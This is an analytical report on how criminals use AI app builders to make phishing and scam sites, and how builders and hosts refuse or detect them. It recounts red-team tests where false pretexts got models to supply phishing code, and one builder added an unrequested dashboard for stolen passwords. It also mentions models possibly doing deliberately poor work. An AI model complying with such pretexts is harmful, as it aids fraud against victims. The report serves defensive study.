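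Generated pages do resemble one another in other ways. In PHISHGEN, 73% of the screenshots belonged to the largest group of similar-looking pages from the same model. The pages were also much simpler than kits, averaging 17 to 49 HTML tags (the labels that mark the parts of a web page), depending on the model, compared with 150 for kits. The models often gave login forms rounded corners and shadows but left out the fonts and line spacing that the genuine sites specify. Kits, by contrast, retained outdated styling code from the older pages their authors had copied.

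Such traces also appear in real attacks. The code of the Brazilian sites contained tidy explanatory comments, including one about what "a real implementation" would do. Kit authors rarely leave such notes, since they usually want their code compact and hard to read. Some buttons and links on the pages did nothing. When Zscaler's researchers asked DeepSite to copy the government's website, the code it produced closely resembled the attackers'.

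Netcraft's *Excessive Emojis as an AI Indicator ✨* describes another sign of AI-generated code: emojis in comments that only a developer would read. Emojis alone aren't enough to identify it, because commercial kits often use them to format the stolen data they send to Telegram, though seldom elsewhere in their code. Netcraft warns that this sign may become less common as the generators improve.

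The larger difficulty is that all these clues suggest that AI wrote a page, and most AI-written websites are legitimate. On a builder, the same models produce honest shops and phishing pages in the same style, so a filter for that style would flag nearly every customer. Ji and colleagues compared their pages with the genuine sites of four large companies, which are much easier to tell from AI-made phishing pages than honest AI-made sites are. They recommend combining clues, especially by looking for a known brand's name on a page that asks for a login or payment. That seems more promising to me than style alone, since most of the generated pages did show the brand's name.

 

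A better logo makes a phishing page more convincing to people but easier for some detectors to find. Phishpedia, the detector in the table, works by matching logos, so it missed most of the generated pages that lacked a good one. It caught 87.5% of GPT-4.1's imitations of Facebook, which usually had a recognisable logo.

Copying can also bring back the shared code that makes kits easy to recognise, because each clone starts with the same code as the original. The Lovable project "ups-flow-harvester", which newcomers could remix, worked much like a kit. Netcraft found that some builders offer a simple option to clone a generated page, which a fraudster could use to launch further attacks. A builder that records which project each copy came from could trace all the related copies, whereas outside researchers have to infer from the code how kits are related.

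### Cost and skill

Netcraft compares AI app builders with kits such as Darcula and Lighthouse, whose ready-made templates are available for a monthly fee. Those payments leave a trail that police can follow. Most builders have a free plan, and an offender who uses up the allowance on one account can open another.

Generating a phishing page costs little. In PHISHGEN, the average page cost $0.71 and took 93 seconds with GPT-5.1, compared with $0.002 and 22 seconds with Gemini. Since about a third of GPT-5.1's usable pages worked, each working page cost roughly $2. These figures cover only model use, not hosting, a domain name or the messages that bring in victims.

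Free phishing kits were already circulating in 2008, so price alone can't explain the appeal of AI builders. A novice with a builder doesn't have to find or trust a criminal seller. Cova and colleagues found back doors in free kits that sent a copy of the stolen passwords to the kit's author. A page written from scratch has no kit author to receive a copy, but a remixed page could still send passwords to its previous owner if the new one overlooks an address left in the code.

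Builders also widen the choice of targets. A kit can imitate only the organisations its author prepared templates for, and all but two of the 503 kits from 2008 covered a single organisation. With a builder, an offender can ask for a copy of almost any site. Netcraft reports that fraudsters increasingly imitate human resources software, benefits portals and suppliers that a company's employees trust but the public may never have heard of. Such a site may have too few potential victims to interest a kit author, but one generated page could be enough for an attack on a single employer.

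Rented kits still have an advantage against well-protected accounts. To pass the PHISHGEN test, a page only had to save a username and password, which is roughly what kits could do in 2008. That isn't enough when the real site also asks for a one-time code, which is why the offenders in the Tycoon campaigns on Lovable still needed a rented relay. An offender may not need a rented kit for a fake parcel delivery page that asks for a card number.

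## How well can a builder refuse to generate a fraudulent site?

An offender can install a phishing kit without anyone's permission, but one who uses a builder has to request the page from a company's software, and the company can refuse. The company is most likely to recognise a request as fraudulent when it names a famous brand and asks for its login page. Many fraudulent sites can be built without such an obvious request, and in trials that security firms published in 2025 and 2026, builders often fulfilled the obvious requests too.

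### Where a refusal can happen

The language model itself may decline to generate a fraudulent site. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the company trains its Claude models to refuse to help with illegal activities and to recognise attempts to create fraudulent content. A builder that uses such a model gets some protection without writing its own filter. The model can use the conversation and any attached screenshot, but usually not the user's identity or their requests in other projects. Training can also protect some brands better than others. In the PHISHGEN tests, Ji and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5 model declined 12% of requests to imitate Facebook and 24% of requests to imitate Wells Fargo.

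A builder can also put a classifier in front of the model. A classifier is a separate program, often itself a language model, that sorts messages into acceptable and unacceptable. Caffeine, another AI app builder, runs every message through classifiers from outside suppliers. If one flags the message, Caffeine builds nothing and charges nothing. Anthropic runs several classifiers at once, each detecting a different kind of harm. When one finds a match, Anthropic can add instructions that steer the model's answer, and in a narrow set of cases it stops the answer entirely. A company can adjust a classifier without retraining the main model, which helps when a new type of scam appears. But a classifier that reads one message at a time has less evidence than the model, which has the whole chat.

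An offender can spread the purpose of a site over several requests that each look ordinary. A check on the whole conversation can put them together. Anthropic does something similar for high-risk uses such as hacking. It summarizes individual interactions and then reviews the summaries for patterns across an account. Caffeine removes blocked messages from the history that its model reads, so that one false alarm doesn't affect the customer's later requests. This is fair to honest customers, but it also means the model gets no sign that the previous request was suspicious.

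A check on the generated code can find things the user never typed, such as a bank's name copied from a screenshot or a form that sends passwords to a Telegram channel. Some of these features have innocent uses. A shop owner might want new orders sent to Telegram, but would be unlikely to want customers' passwords sent there. The check also has to run again each time a request changes the code.

Finally, a company can act against the account. Under the rules Lovable (2025) published in September, repeat offenders would lose their accounts and get no refund for unused credits. Caffeine reserves such penalties for clear, repeated violations, and doesn't punish anyone for setting off a filter by accident. Account history is the best evidence of persistence, since a student might ask for one bank's login page but is unlikely to ask for 12 different banks' login pages in a week.

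Model providers also act against accounts. Anthropic issues warnings, closes accounts in severe cases and tries to block fraudulent sign-ups. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) includes case studies of romance scams and of two scam operations it named "Date Bait" and "False Witness". These measures are harder to apply to people who reach the model through a builder, because the provider's customer is then the builder, and closing its account would also cut off every honest user. To stop one offender, the provider would need the builder either to identify individual users or to act on the provider's warnings.

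### Why the request often can't settle the matter

The manager of a small bakery chain might ask a builder for a staff login page with the company's name, logo and colours. An offender who wants the staff's passwords could send the same message. The difference is whether the bakery authorised the page, which the builder can't determine from the request.

Unit 42 researchers gave an unnamed builder a one-sentence description of their employer, Palo Alto Networks. Within seconds, it generated a plausible corporate site with pages about the company's products, though without its visual design. The builder asked for an email address but didn't require a Palo Alto Networks one. The researchers didn't publish the site, but they treated the result as evidence of missing safeguards. However, an employee with a legitimate assignment could have typed the same sentence, and a filter that blocked it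 would also block most businesses that describe themselves to a builder.

Requests that name a famous brand are easier to judge. Few people who ask a free builder for a large bank's login page work for that bank, so the bank's name is a strong warning sign. It isn't proof, because designers copy well-known pages for practice and security staff copy them for training. Names are a much weaker sign for little-known targets such as benefits portals, because a filter can't match a name that isn't on its list.

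A request for a scam shop may contain nothing that identifies it as fraudulent. An honest trader and a fraudster can send the same request for a shop with discounted trainers, customer reviews and card payments, and the fraud happens only after the site is built. Fake investment sites are slightly easier to detect because selling investments usually requires a licence. Lovable's *Platform Rules* (2026) prohibit both unlicensed financial services and fake investment offers. A builder could enforce the first prohibition by asking for a licence number and looking it up, but it has no equivalent way to check whether a shop has the trainers it advertises.

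Redirectors are also hard to refuse, because a page with a captcha and a link doesn't need a brand name, a password field or a database. The largest campaign that Proofpoint recorded on Lovable used the platform only for such a page, so even a perfect filter for imitation login pages could have missed it.

One response is to block whenever there is doubt. *GuardPhish* (2026), a paper on preventing the use of open models for phishing, includes instructions for a classifier to label a request as phishing rather than legitimate if the intent is uncertain or if someone "could reasonably" use it to deceive people. For a builder, that rule would cover the bakery's login page and probably the trainer shop too. It might be acceptable in a tool that seldom receives such requests, but login pages and shops are a large part of what builders sell.

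Instead of making the page as requested or refusing, a builder can make a generic login page without the brand, as GPT-5 often did in Ji and colleagues' tests. It can also ask the manager to confirm a bakery email address, or let anyone build the page but require proof of authority before publishing it. Caffeine runs a related check, screening domain names for brand impersonation before customers can register them. Such checks would delay some honest customers, but far fewer than a rule against login pages. They wouldn't help with the trainer shop, whose owner isn't claiming to be anyone else.

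### Lovable's rule against copies

Lovable has tried to avoid judging intent for one type of site. Its September 2025 rules banned creating one-to-one copies of known sites and digital services that use the names and logos of existing businesses. Lovable said it would treat these copies as malicious and remove them. The February 2026 version keeps that penalty but prohibits "publishing or sharing" the copies rather than creating them.

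Under the rule, Lovable's staff don't have to prove that a copy was used to steal anything, or wait for a victim to complain. If someone publishes an exact copy of PayPal's login page, the resemblance is enough for a violation. The rule also makes the decision easier to explain to the person who published the page.

The rule doesn't cover the invented shop, and "one-to-one" is a strict standard for phishing pages. People in Ji and colleagues' study rated the average AI-generated imitation as only slightly similar to the original. Lovable has to rely on other rules for rough copies. The 2026 version separately bans impersonating a brand in a way that could confuse others, and fake login pages that trick people into giving up sensitive information. Those rules cover more phishing sites, but applying them requires the judgements about deception that the copying rule was meant to avoid.

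Refusals burden people who have good reasons to copy a site. A web agency that moves a client's old site to Lovable may have to reproduce it exactly, including the name and logo. A student may rebuild a streaming service's home page as an exercise. A company's security team may want an imitation of its own login page for a phishing drill, which tests whether staff fall for a fake phishing message.

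The change in wording helps the student most, since the copying rule no longer forbids a private exercise. The agency still has a problem when it shares the work with the client or publishes it. It might argue that the client owns the trademark, but the rule doesn't mention permission. The security team has the hardest case. Lovable's section on deceptive behaviour allows educational content, and fictional or artistic imitations if they are labelled, but a drill labelled as a drill won't show who would have been fooled. Lovable reserves the final say on what its rules mean, so a security team would be wise to ask before starting.

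I think the 2026 wording is the better rule. When someone tries to publish a copy, Lovable can examine the finished page, its address and the account behind it, and a harmless exercise may never be published. But the prohibited page already exists by then, and a paying customer can download the code and host it elsewhere. So Lovable may still block some copies while users are building them, especially under its ban on creating sites that try to steal passwords or money.

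Outside testing also informed Lovable's new rules and its safety policies, according to *Building Boldly, Responsibly* (Berger, 2026). Alice, a company that tests AI products for misuse, worked with Lovable's trust and safety team to simulate abuse by users who hide what they want or change direction during a conversation. A check on single messages is likely to miss these cases. Alice's article gives no figures for how often the simulated abuse succeeded, before or after the changes. It also promotes the partnership, so it is better evidence that Lovable looked for these weaknesses than that it fixed them.

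### What happened when researchers asked

Guardio Labs' *VibeScamming* (2025) is the most detailed public test that includes an app builder. In April 2025, the security firm's researchers opened free accounts with ChatGPT, Claude and Lovable and posed as a novice criminal planning to send text messages that led to a fake Microsoft login page. They gave each product the same scripted requests, which branched depending on whether it complied. If it refused, they tried a fixed set of false explanations for the request.

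The researchers first asked for the basic scheme, then for improvements to five parts of it: the page's appearance, avoiding detection, hosting, collecting passwords and writing the messages. They awarded up to 380 points for complying and for how useful the result would be to a criminal. They then converted the total to a score out of 10, where 10 meant the greatest resistance to abuse.

ChatGPT and Claude refused the first request, but supplied code once the researchers gave a false reason for wanting it. Lovable built the fake login page immediately and put it online at an address that resembled Microsoft's name. It initially declined to send the text messages or store the passwords, but later in the test it helped with both and added a dashboard for viewing the stolen passwords, which the researchers hadn't requested.

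The table shows some of the results. C# Corner's *VibeScamming and Phishing* lists the final scores, from which the totals out of 380 are calculated. A higher total means the builder gave the offender more help, while a higher final score means it resisted more.

| Measure | ChatGPT | Claude | Lovable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with the first request (points out of 50) | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Help with hosting (points out of 20) | 4 | 11 | 19 |
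| Whole test (approximate points out of 380) | 76 | 217 | 312 |
| Final resistance score (out of 10) | 8.0 | 4.3 | 1.8 |

These scores reflect both how willing a product was to help and how good it was at making websites. ChatGPT's first phishing page had no working submit button, which counted in its favour. Lovable got 19 points for hosting largely because it is designed to host everything its users make. The gap between 8.0 and 1.8 therefore exaggerates the difference in refusals, but the products did differ. ChatGPT repeatedly declined to copy the Microsoft page from a screenshot, while Lovable produced a near-identical copy.

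The benchmark also covers only one scenario and one imitated brand, and it is now 20 months old. Lovable introduced its checks on users' requests three months after the test, so its score of 1.8 doesn't reflect them. Guardio called the benchmark version 1.0 and planned to add more platforms and scenarios, but it doesn't appear to have published a second round.

Other firms ran less formal trials in 2025. Proofpoint needed only one or two requests to get working phishing sites from Lovable, including the server code. It also got a ClickFix page, which tricks visitors into running harmful commands on their own computers. The researchers met no guardrails, and Lovable added its own deceptive wording to encourage visitors to interact with the page. The tests seem to predate Lovable's July changes, which Proofpoint expected to make such sites harder to create.

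In a video for Axios, Okta's researchers similarly used v0 to make a convincing copy of Okta's login page with a single plain request. De la Hoz confirms they could reproduce the kind of page attackers had been making. Vercel then began working with Okta on a way for outsiders to report abuse of v0, which would help get such pages removed but wouldn't help v0 refuse to generate them.

Rubín and colleagues at Gen used the free versions of several builders to imitate TikTok and the cryptocurrency exchanges Coinbase and Binance. They pasted in requests written by an AI and usually got what they wanted without further changes. But they generated only the designs, with no working system to collect passwords. Their trial is evidence that the builders would copy a brand's appearance, but it doesn't establish whether they would have helped to steal from its customers.

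None of these firms reported how many of their requests a builder refused. A researcher can report that a builder produced a phishing page whether it took one attempt or fifty, but a builder that requires fifty has a much better filter. A novice might give up long before the fiftieth attempt, and the builder could close the account by then.

The 2026 evidence is more mixed. Netcraft examined several builders and found that most filtered users' requests, but inconsistently. Its staff made their two unpublished clones "with minimal difficulty". Netcraft also found AI-written warnings about phishing in live fraudulent pages, which suggests that a model can generate a warning and still deliver the page. A news summary, Particle.news' *AI Site Builder Lovable Still Fuels Phishing and Malware Despite New Safeguards*, says that independent tests still produced fraudulent sites on Lovable after it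 added its protections. These reports show that the filters can fail, but not how often.

*Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (Malloy and Tegawende, 2026) describes a larger test of 40 models working as coding agents, meaning that they could create files and run programs. The researchers gave each model a screenshot of a website to copy and a false but legitimate-sounding purpose, and they report that none refused.

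The models were much less consistent at producing a usable copy. At least 16 made no page that the researchers could open and screenshot. On a scale that set the closest copy in the study at 100%, only three models, all from OpenAI's GPT-5 family, scored above 90%. Most of the others that made a working page scored below about 30%. Malloy and Tegawende suggest that some models may have recognised the danger and deliberately done poor work.

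One result also makes me doubt that there were no refusals. Claude Opus 4.5 produced no working page, and the researchers recorded only about 520 tokens (words or parts of words) for it, far too few for a set of websites. Most models used hundreds of thousands. This could have been a technical failure, or a refusal that the researchers didn't count as one.

Malloy and Tegawende used a programming tool, so their study, like PHISHGEN, didn't test an app builder's filters. The largest tests from 2026 therefore provide little evidence about whether Lovable or Vercel would refuse the same requests today.

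### What 1,000 blocked projects a day can tell us

Lovable has published one figure about its own filters. In August 2025, *Lovable is where vibe coding meets security* (Andriushchenko, 2025), an article on the company's website, reported that an automated system was blocking about 1,000 different projects a day. The system checked content against more than a dozen Lovable policies. It blocked phishing, malware and impersonation, among other things, but Andriushchenko doesn't say how many of the 1,000 projects involved any of these three. Lovable's rules at the time also covered pornography, hate speech and the sale of illegal drugs.

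Even if every blocked project had been a phishing site, the figure wouldn't show how well the filter worked. The filter would have stopped about 95% of phishing projects if users had started 1,050 a day, but only 10% if they had started 10,000. The number blocked could rise because the filter improved, more offenders arrived, or the filter began to block honest customers. One persistent offender could also account for several projects.

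Andriushchenko adds that Lovable's staff had taken down more than 300 sites in the previous two weeks. At 1,000 a day, the automated system would have blocked about 14,000 projects in that time, or about 98% of the combined total. Its share of all fraudulent projects would be lower if staff missed any, because neither figure includes those sites. Proofpoint was still detecting tens of thousands of dangerous Lovable URLs a month during 2025.

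Lovable could use its own records to produce more useful numbers than a daily total. When Proofpoint or anyone else reports a confirmed phishing site, Lovable can check whether its filter flagged the chat that created the site. The share of confirmed sites that weren't flagged would give a rough idea of how much the filter misses. Reviewing a random sample of blocked projects would show how often the filter stops legitimate work. Neither check would be perfect, partly because some phishing sites are never reported.

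### Honest customers who get blocked

No builder in these accounts publishes what share of its refusals are mistakes. Caffeine says its mistakes happen because its classifiers look for patterns in text and can't judge intent, and because it sets them to err on the side of caution. A customer can set them off by pasting in text from another website or by describing an app in words that happen to match a pattern. Caffeine advises such customers to rephrase the request, which they can do immediately and for free. An offender can also keep rephrasing, at least until Caffeine acts against the account.

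Lovable also acknowledges that it can flag legitimate projects as phishing. Its help page, *Project Blocked/Taken Down*, promises to restore these projects after an appeal and tells owners to appeal by email. But the February 2026 rules direct owners to an online form and warn that Lovable won't review submissions that are incomplete or sent to the wrong inbox. An owner who follows the wrong instructions could lose time while their site is offline.

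Two customers of Firebase, Google's service for building and hosting apps, complained that their legitimate sites had been wrongly flagged. *False Positive* (Bawou market, 2025) describes a new online shop that Chrome began to label as dangerous immediately after the owner added a login page. *URGENT* (topical.pro, 2026) reports that Google suspended a site of study guides for phishing, although it had no login form and asked for no personal information. The site did name exam boards, which may have looked like impersonation.

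Both accounts come from the owners, and neither involves a builder refusing a request. But they suggest that a login form or another organisation's name can be enough to get an honest site into trouble, and a filter on requests would have to rely on many of the same signs. A mistaken refusal is usually less harmful than a mistaken suspension, because the customer can try again before anyone depends on the site. If a host suspends a working shop by mistake, the owner may lose sales until someone reads the appeal.

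## What can a host detect when a site is published and afterwards?

Once a site is built, the company hosting it can examine what the site does instead of guessing the customer's intent from a request. For example, it can check who runs a bakery's staff login page and where the passwords go. It can also see much of what sites hide from outside scanners. It is less clear how much fraud hosts catch this way. Neither Lovable nor Vercel has published an error rate, and even a low rate could wrongly flag hundreds of honest sites every day.

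### The view from inside

An outside scanner, such as one that an email filter uses, loads a page much as a visitor would and gets the text, the pictures and any code that runs in the browser. It can also look up who registered the domain name and whose servers answer. These lookups reveal little about a page on a platform subdomain. The records for a fake parcel page and an honest plumber's page on lovable.app would look much the same. *PhiShark2026* (2026), a dataset for phishing research, leaves free-hosted pages out of such comparisons because the records often describe the provider rather than the customer.

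A builder that hosts its customers' sites has more to go on.

| Evidence | Outside scanner | Host |
|---|---|---|
| Page | The version it receives | All the files on its servers |
| Server functions | Their replies | Their code |
| Form data | The first address that receives it | Where the app forwards it next |
| History | Any copies the scanner saved | Earlier versions and, at a builder, the chat |
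| Account | Usually nothing | Contact and payment details, other projects |
| Traffic | Nothing | When visitors came and what they received |

Some of this evidence appears only after people have visited the site. A new site that gets 3,000 visits in an hour, nearly all from links in emails, may be a phishing site, or it may belong to a shop that has just sent out its first newsletter. The host can find out which by reading the page.

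The code is the most useful item in the table because it weakens cloaking. *Vercel-hosted RMM abuse campaign evolves with Telegram C2 for victim filtering* (2026), by Cloudflare, a company that protects websites and carries their traffic, describes a case from November 2025 to January 2026. Emails about unpaid invoices led to pages on vercel.app, which recorded each visitor's IP address, location, device and browser and sent them to a Telegram channel. The server then screened visitors, offering no download to researchers and automated scanners but giving people who passed a genuine remote-access program that would let the attackers control their computers.

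This campaign delivered software rather than a fake login, but phishing kits hide in similar ways. According to Cloudflare, RaccoonO365, a rented kit that imitates Microsoft 365, checks for signs of an automated browser and disables the tools for inspecting a page's code.

Disabling those tools doesn't hinder a company that has the site's files. If the filter runs as a server function on the host's machines, the host can read its code without having to get past it. The filter may even suggest that the site is malicious. Honest sites also sort visitors, to show prices in the right currency or keep out bots, but an invoice page has little reason to send each visitor's details to Telegram before it opens.

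Offenders can still hide the decision by making it on a server elsewhere. The host can then see that the page contacts an unfamiliar address, but not what that server does. Disguised code is another obstacle, because seeing a function helps the host only slightly if it can't tell what the function does.

### Matching a page to a brand

Phishpedia, the detector that missed most of the AI-generated pages in PHISHGEN, is the standard example of brand matching. One neural network finds the logos in a screenshot of the page, and a second compares them with a stored collection of logos from well-known brands. If one matches, Phishpedia checks whether the page's address belongs to that brand. For example, it flags a page that shows a Microsoft logo at an address Microsoft doesn't own.

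Ji, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, tested Phishpedia and six other systems on 451,514 real phishing pages collected between July 2021 and July 2023. Performance was 20.7% lower than on the tidier collections that developers had used. PhishZoo, which uses the oldest kind of matching, caught 78% of the phishing pages but also flagged 93% of the legitimate ones, so a host could have got a similar result by flagging nearly everything.

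Part of the difficulty was that the detectors had no reference material for many of the imitated brands. Their list covered 277 brands, but it included only 110 of the 270 that the phishing pages imitated. About 31% of the pages imitated a brand that wasn't on the list. The proportion on a real platform could be quite different, because the researchers took at most 1,000 pages from each group of lookalikes. Even so, a host that relies on a fixed list will miss lesser-known targets, and it has to update the list when a brand changes its logo.

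Reading a page's text helps when the logo is missing or unfamiliar. *KnowPhish* (2024) describes a system that stores many logos and alternative brand names. If no logo matches, the system looks for the brand's name in the page's code and address. This should work well for app builders, because the pages in PHISHGEN usually included the brand's name even when they had no usable logo.

The results also depend on the logo software. In PHISHGEN, Ji and colleagues used a general image-recognition service that found no logo on any Wells Fargo page, whether AI or a kit author had made it. Phishpedia, however, flagged nine of the 19 Wells Fargo kits. The image service probably missed the bank's logo, so some of the pages that seemed to lack it may have had it.

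The address check needs changing on a builder. No brand owns a lovable.app subdomain unless it is a customer, so every page there with a recognised logo would fail. That would include the bakery's site, which might show Instagram's logo in the footer and PayPal's at the checkout. *VisualPhishNet* (2019), which compares whole pages rather than logos alone, warned that a harmless page containing another site's logo could be falsely matched to that site.

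The subdomain a customer chooses can help a host tell fraudulent sites from legitimate ones. Gen lists fraudulent addresses that combine a brand with a word such as "login", "wallet" or "verify", and others that misspell the brand, as in "coiinbase". A host can check for both patterns before the page goes live. The clue is weaker when Lovable suggested the name, since the offender may simply have accepted it.

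The information a page requests is better evidence of phishing than a brand's logo. Thousands of honest apps need a password, and a shop may need a card number. A parcel delivery page has much less reason to request a code that the visitor's bank has just sent by text message. Hardly any honest site needs a cryptocurrency wallet's recovery phrase, the list of words that gives whoever holds it complete control of the wallet. A host can therefore check the form when a page shows a brand's logo, then check where the data goes if the form requests suspicious information.

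### Following the data

An outside scanner may have to submit a form to discover that a site such as the fake UPS page sends card details to Telegram. If a server function forwards the details, submitting the form won't reveal where they go, but the host can read the function. The host can then search other customers' code for the same Telegram account, which is likely to find more of the offender's sites than a search for UPS logos.

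This works less well if the offender keeps the stolen data in the project's own database, as an honest shop would keep its orders. *Lovable-Apps* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports on a study by Crissy Field, a security firm in Hamburg, which found 159,041 Lovable projects in a public web archive. Of these, 34,545 stored data in Supabase, the database service that Lovable connects to most often, so a form that writes to Supabase is ordinary.

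In these cases, the host can look at how the database is organised. A table with columns for card numbers, security codes and text-message codes would be odd for a delivery company's tracking page. The host can see the column names without opening any customer's records, which matters because a business such as a clinic may accept fraud checks but not want its host to read its patients' names.

Crissy Field also found that 24,664 of the projects sent database entries to visitors who hadn't logged in. Some of those entries, such as product lists, were presumably meant to be public, but 7,403 projects exposed email addresses. A phishing site with the same fault would expose its victims' details to other thieves.

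### Comparing code and grouping projects

Hosts can also compare uploaded files with known phishing kits before anyone visits the page. *Classification of Web Phishing Kits for early detection by platform providers* tested part of this approach on 2,245 kits from a public collection. Venturi and colleagues first searched the code for known tricks and found methods of turning away unwanted visitors in 920 kits (41%) and disguised code in 376 (17%).

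They then trained six types of classifier to recognise the two groups from more general features, including the number of files and folders, the functions the code used, and whether the kit emailed stolen data, sent it through Telegram or saved it to a file. They used 80% of the kits for training and the rest for testing. The best classifier found 95% of the kits that turned visitors away, and 98% of the kits it flagged did so. Its F1 score, which combines the two measures, was 0.964 out of 1. For disguised code the F1 score was 0.852, because about a fifth of the flagged kits had none.

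Training on only 20% of the kits barely reduced the scores, to 0.947 and 0.833, so the method may also work for a host with a small collection. The result fits the evidence that kit authors copy heavily from one another.

The setup made the first task easier than it sounds. A kit could be labelled evasive because it had a robots.txt file with a rule to keep search engines out, and the classifiers also received the presence of a robots.txt file as a feature. The researchers tried to test for unfamiliar tricks by leaving one method out of the labels and then testing on kits that used it. On average, the classifiers still recognised over 84% of the evasive kits. But many of those kits used several methods, so the classifiers had probably learned to recognise them by another one.

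For a host, the larger problem is that every item in the collection was a phishing kit, so the classifiers learned only to tell evasive kits from other kits. The study has no figure for how many honest sites they would flag. Venturi and colleagues suggest that hosts could reject any code containing the evasion tricks in the study, but that would be a mistake at most hosts because many honest sites use robots.txt to keep search engines out of their admin pages. The classifiers' features also suit kits written in PHP, while Lovable and v0 mainly write JavaScript and TypeScript. An app builder would need to train its own classifier on data that includes honest customers' projects.

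A host can more easily use a narrower finding, that authors had signed 514 of the kits. One name appeared on 42 kits, all of which blocked unwanted visitors. Searching for known signatures will miss most phishing sites but will seldom flag a legitimate one.

Pages that AI writes on request have no kit author's signature, so hosts need other ways to connect them. The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) describes a recent case in which attackers promoted fake game cheats through 3,501 Spaces on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and small apps, and 1,559 code repositories on GitHub. One installer contained software that steals information from Windows computers. Checking thousands of projects one at a time would be slow, but once a host has confirmed that a few are malicious, it can search for others with the same text, files or download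 links.

Grouping pages by brand would have been less useful in another case, on Hugging Face. *Hackers used Hugging Face's AI site builder to create fake Microsoft login* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the security firm Aikido found 42 phishing pages there, 29 of them built with the DeepSite app. The 42 pages imitated 28 brands, an average of 1.5 pages per brand. If the same people made several of the pages, Hugging Face would be more likely to connect those pages by their accounts, their code or where they sent victims' data than by brand.

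Grouping sites by appearance is risky on an AI app builder, because honest pages and phishing pages share the same AI-made style. A shared Telegram or payment account is much rarer, so it is stronger evidence that sites are connected. Hosts also need to be careful about the first decision in a group, because one mistake can spread to every match. For example, if a web agency made forty restaurant sites from one template, a false alarm about the template could take all forty offline.

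### Redirectors, later changes and invented shops

Redirectors contain little for these methods to find. The host can read the link in the code and follow it, but the next site may filter visitors and show the host's scanner a harmless page.

The redirector can still look suspicious by itself. A legitimate captcha normally protects something on the same site, such as a comment form. One that only sends people to an unrelated domain deserves a closer look, especially if that domain is only about a week old. Some offenders also choose subdomain names that describe what the page does. Trend Micro's examples include "captcha-office-redirect" and "captcha-link-gateway", which a host could have noticed without opening the page.

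A site can also change after passing a check. Scanning a Lovable site each time it is published should catch edits to its code. But a page may load text from a database or pictures from another company's server, and these can change without the site being published again. The host therefore needs to recheck even sites that seem unchanged, and to check again whenever a customer edits a server function or connects a new domain.

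Earlier versions of a site help the host decide how to respond to a phishing page. If a dog walker's site has been online for a year and suddenly contains a Microsoft login page, someone may have taken over the account. Restoring the previous version and contacting the owner would remove the phishing page and keep the business online, whereas closing the account would punish the dog walker.

Scam shops with invented names are harder to detect because they don't copy a known brand's logo. The host might notice that a shop shares product photographs, wording or a payment account with shops it has already removed. A new shop with original text may have no such connections, in which case the useful evidence comes from customers who paid and received nothing. Making it easy for them to complain will help the host find these shops more than improving its logo detector will.

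Custom domains make less difference to the host than to outside investigators. KELA needed a leftover icon to recognise Lovable's sites, but Lovable doesn't, because it still hosts the sites that paying customers connect to their own domains, as Proofpoint notes. The address check also becomes more useful. A page with a bank's logo is probably genuine if it's on the bank's own domain, but very likely to be phishing if it's on a new domain that resembles the bank's. The host loses the ability to check a site only when the customer moves the code to another host.

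### What Lovable, Cloudflare and Vercel do

In July 2025, Lovable began scanning published projects automatically every day. A daily scan catches pages that change after publication, but such a page could stay online for most of a day before the next scan.

Later that year, Lovable added a scan by Guardio, the security firm whose researchers had given it the lowest score in their April test. Guardio feeds newly created Lovable sites into the engine it built to warn its own customers about dangerous pages. The engine looks for phishing, impersonation and scams, and for "bridge pages" that conceal illicit activity, a category that should include redirectors. Unlike an ordinary blocklist, it doesn't have to wait for a new address to acquire a bad reputation.

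Sources differ on when Guardio's engine scans Lovable sites. CTech's *Vibe coding unicorn Lovable and Israel's Guardio partner to tackle AI-generated web* reports that Lovable can block harmful sites before publication, while Igor Andriushchenko, Lovable's head of security, says the scan happens when a site is published. Guardio's announcement doesn't mention access to server functions or account histories. If the engine only loads the page from outside, cloaking could defeat it as it defeats other scanners, unless Lovable's own checks catch what the engine misses.

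Guardio credits the arrangement with preventing "millions of harmful site visits", but doesn't explain how it counted them. It gives no detection rate and no number of legitimate sites flagged by mistake. Lovable's takedown figures don't show how well the scanning works either, because Andriushchenko didn't say how many of the removals began with a scan.

Cloudflare (2025) has described its own process in more detail. A scanner loads the page at a reported address and records its code and network requests. Classifiers assess these, and other tools compare the page's details with lists of known threats. Rules based on how Cloudflare's investigators handled similar reports then recommend a decision, and investigators look at the unclear cases.

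Cloudflare resolved 37% of phishing reports automatically in the first half of 2024 and 78% in the second half, after it introduced the new tools. Resolving a report can mean dismissing it, since some people report legitimate sites by mistake or to harm a competitor. The increase therefore shows how much work Cloudflare took off its investigators, not how often the automatic decisions were right.

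Vercel's transparency report, required by the EU's Digital Services Act, has the most useful figures on who finds phishing. The figures count reports that led Vercel to act.

| Type | Found by Vercel | Reported by others | Vercel's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 3,851 | 4,609 | 46% |
| Cryptocurrency phishing | 18 | 266 | 6% |

Vercel's report doesn't state the period it covers. It describes automatic notices that Vercel was introducing in 2024, so Vercel probably wrote it that year. According to the European Commission, the law requires these reports at least once a year. If this one covers twelve months, which is a guess, Vercel acted on about 23 ordinary phishing cases a day. The figures almost certainly predate most of the 2025 growth in abuse of AI app builders, and they don't separate sites made with v0 from the rest of Vercel's hosting.

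Vercel found 46% of the known phishing cases itself, but its detection rate is lower if some cases were missed by everyone. Outsiders reported more than half of the known cases, even though Vercel had access to the code and the accounts. Outsiders' share was much larger for cryptocurrency phishing, possibly because a page that asks visitors to connect a wallet may have no password form for a detector to flag. Cryptocurrency companies may also be unusually quick to report imitations.

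For ordinary phishing, Vercel suspended the service in 4,443 cases, restricted the account in 3,606 and hid the content in 411. The figures have no separate category for scam shops. Some may be among the 4,129 cases of "platform misuse", so we can't tell from the figures whether Vercel finds scam shops as readily as copied login pages.

Publitas, which hosts online catalogues, found a much larger share itself. It detected 45 of the 47 phishing cases it acted on in 2025 (Publitas, 2026). A catalogue service gives offenders less freedom than a host that runs almost any code, so Vercel probably couldn't match that share by copying Publitas's methods.

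### When most alarms are false

Suppose customers publish 100,000 sites in a day and 500 of them are fraudulent. A detector that catches 95% of fraudulent sites and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones would find 475 frauds and miss 25. It would also flag 995 of the 99,500 honest sites, so only about a third of the host's 1,470 alarms would be correct.

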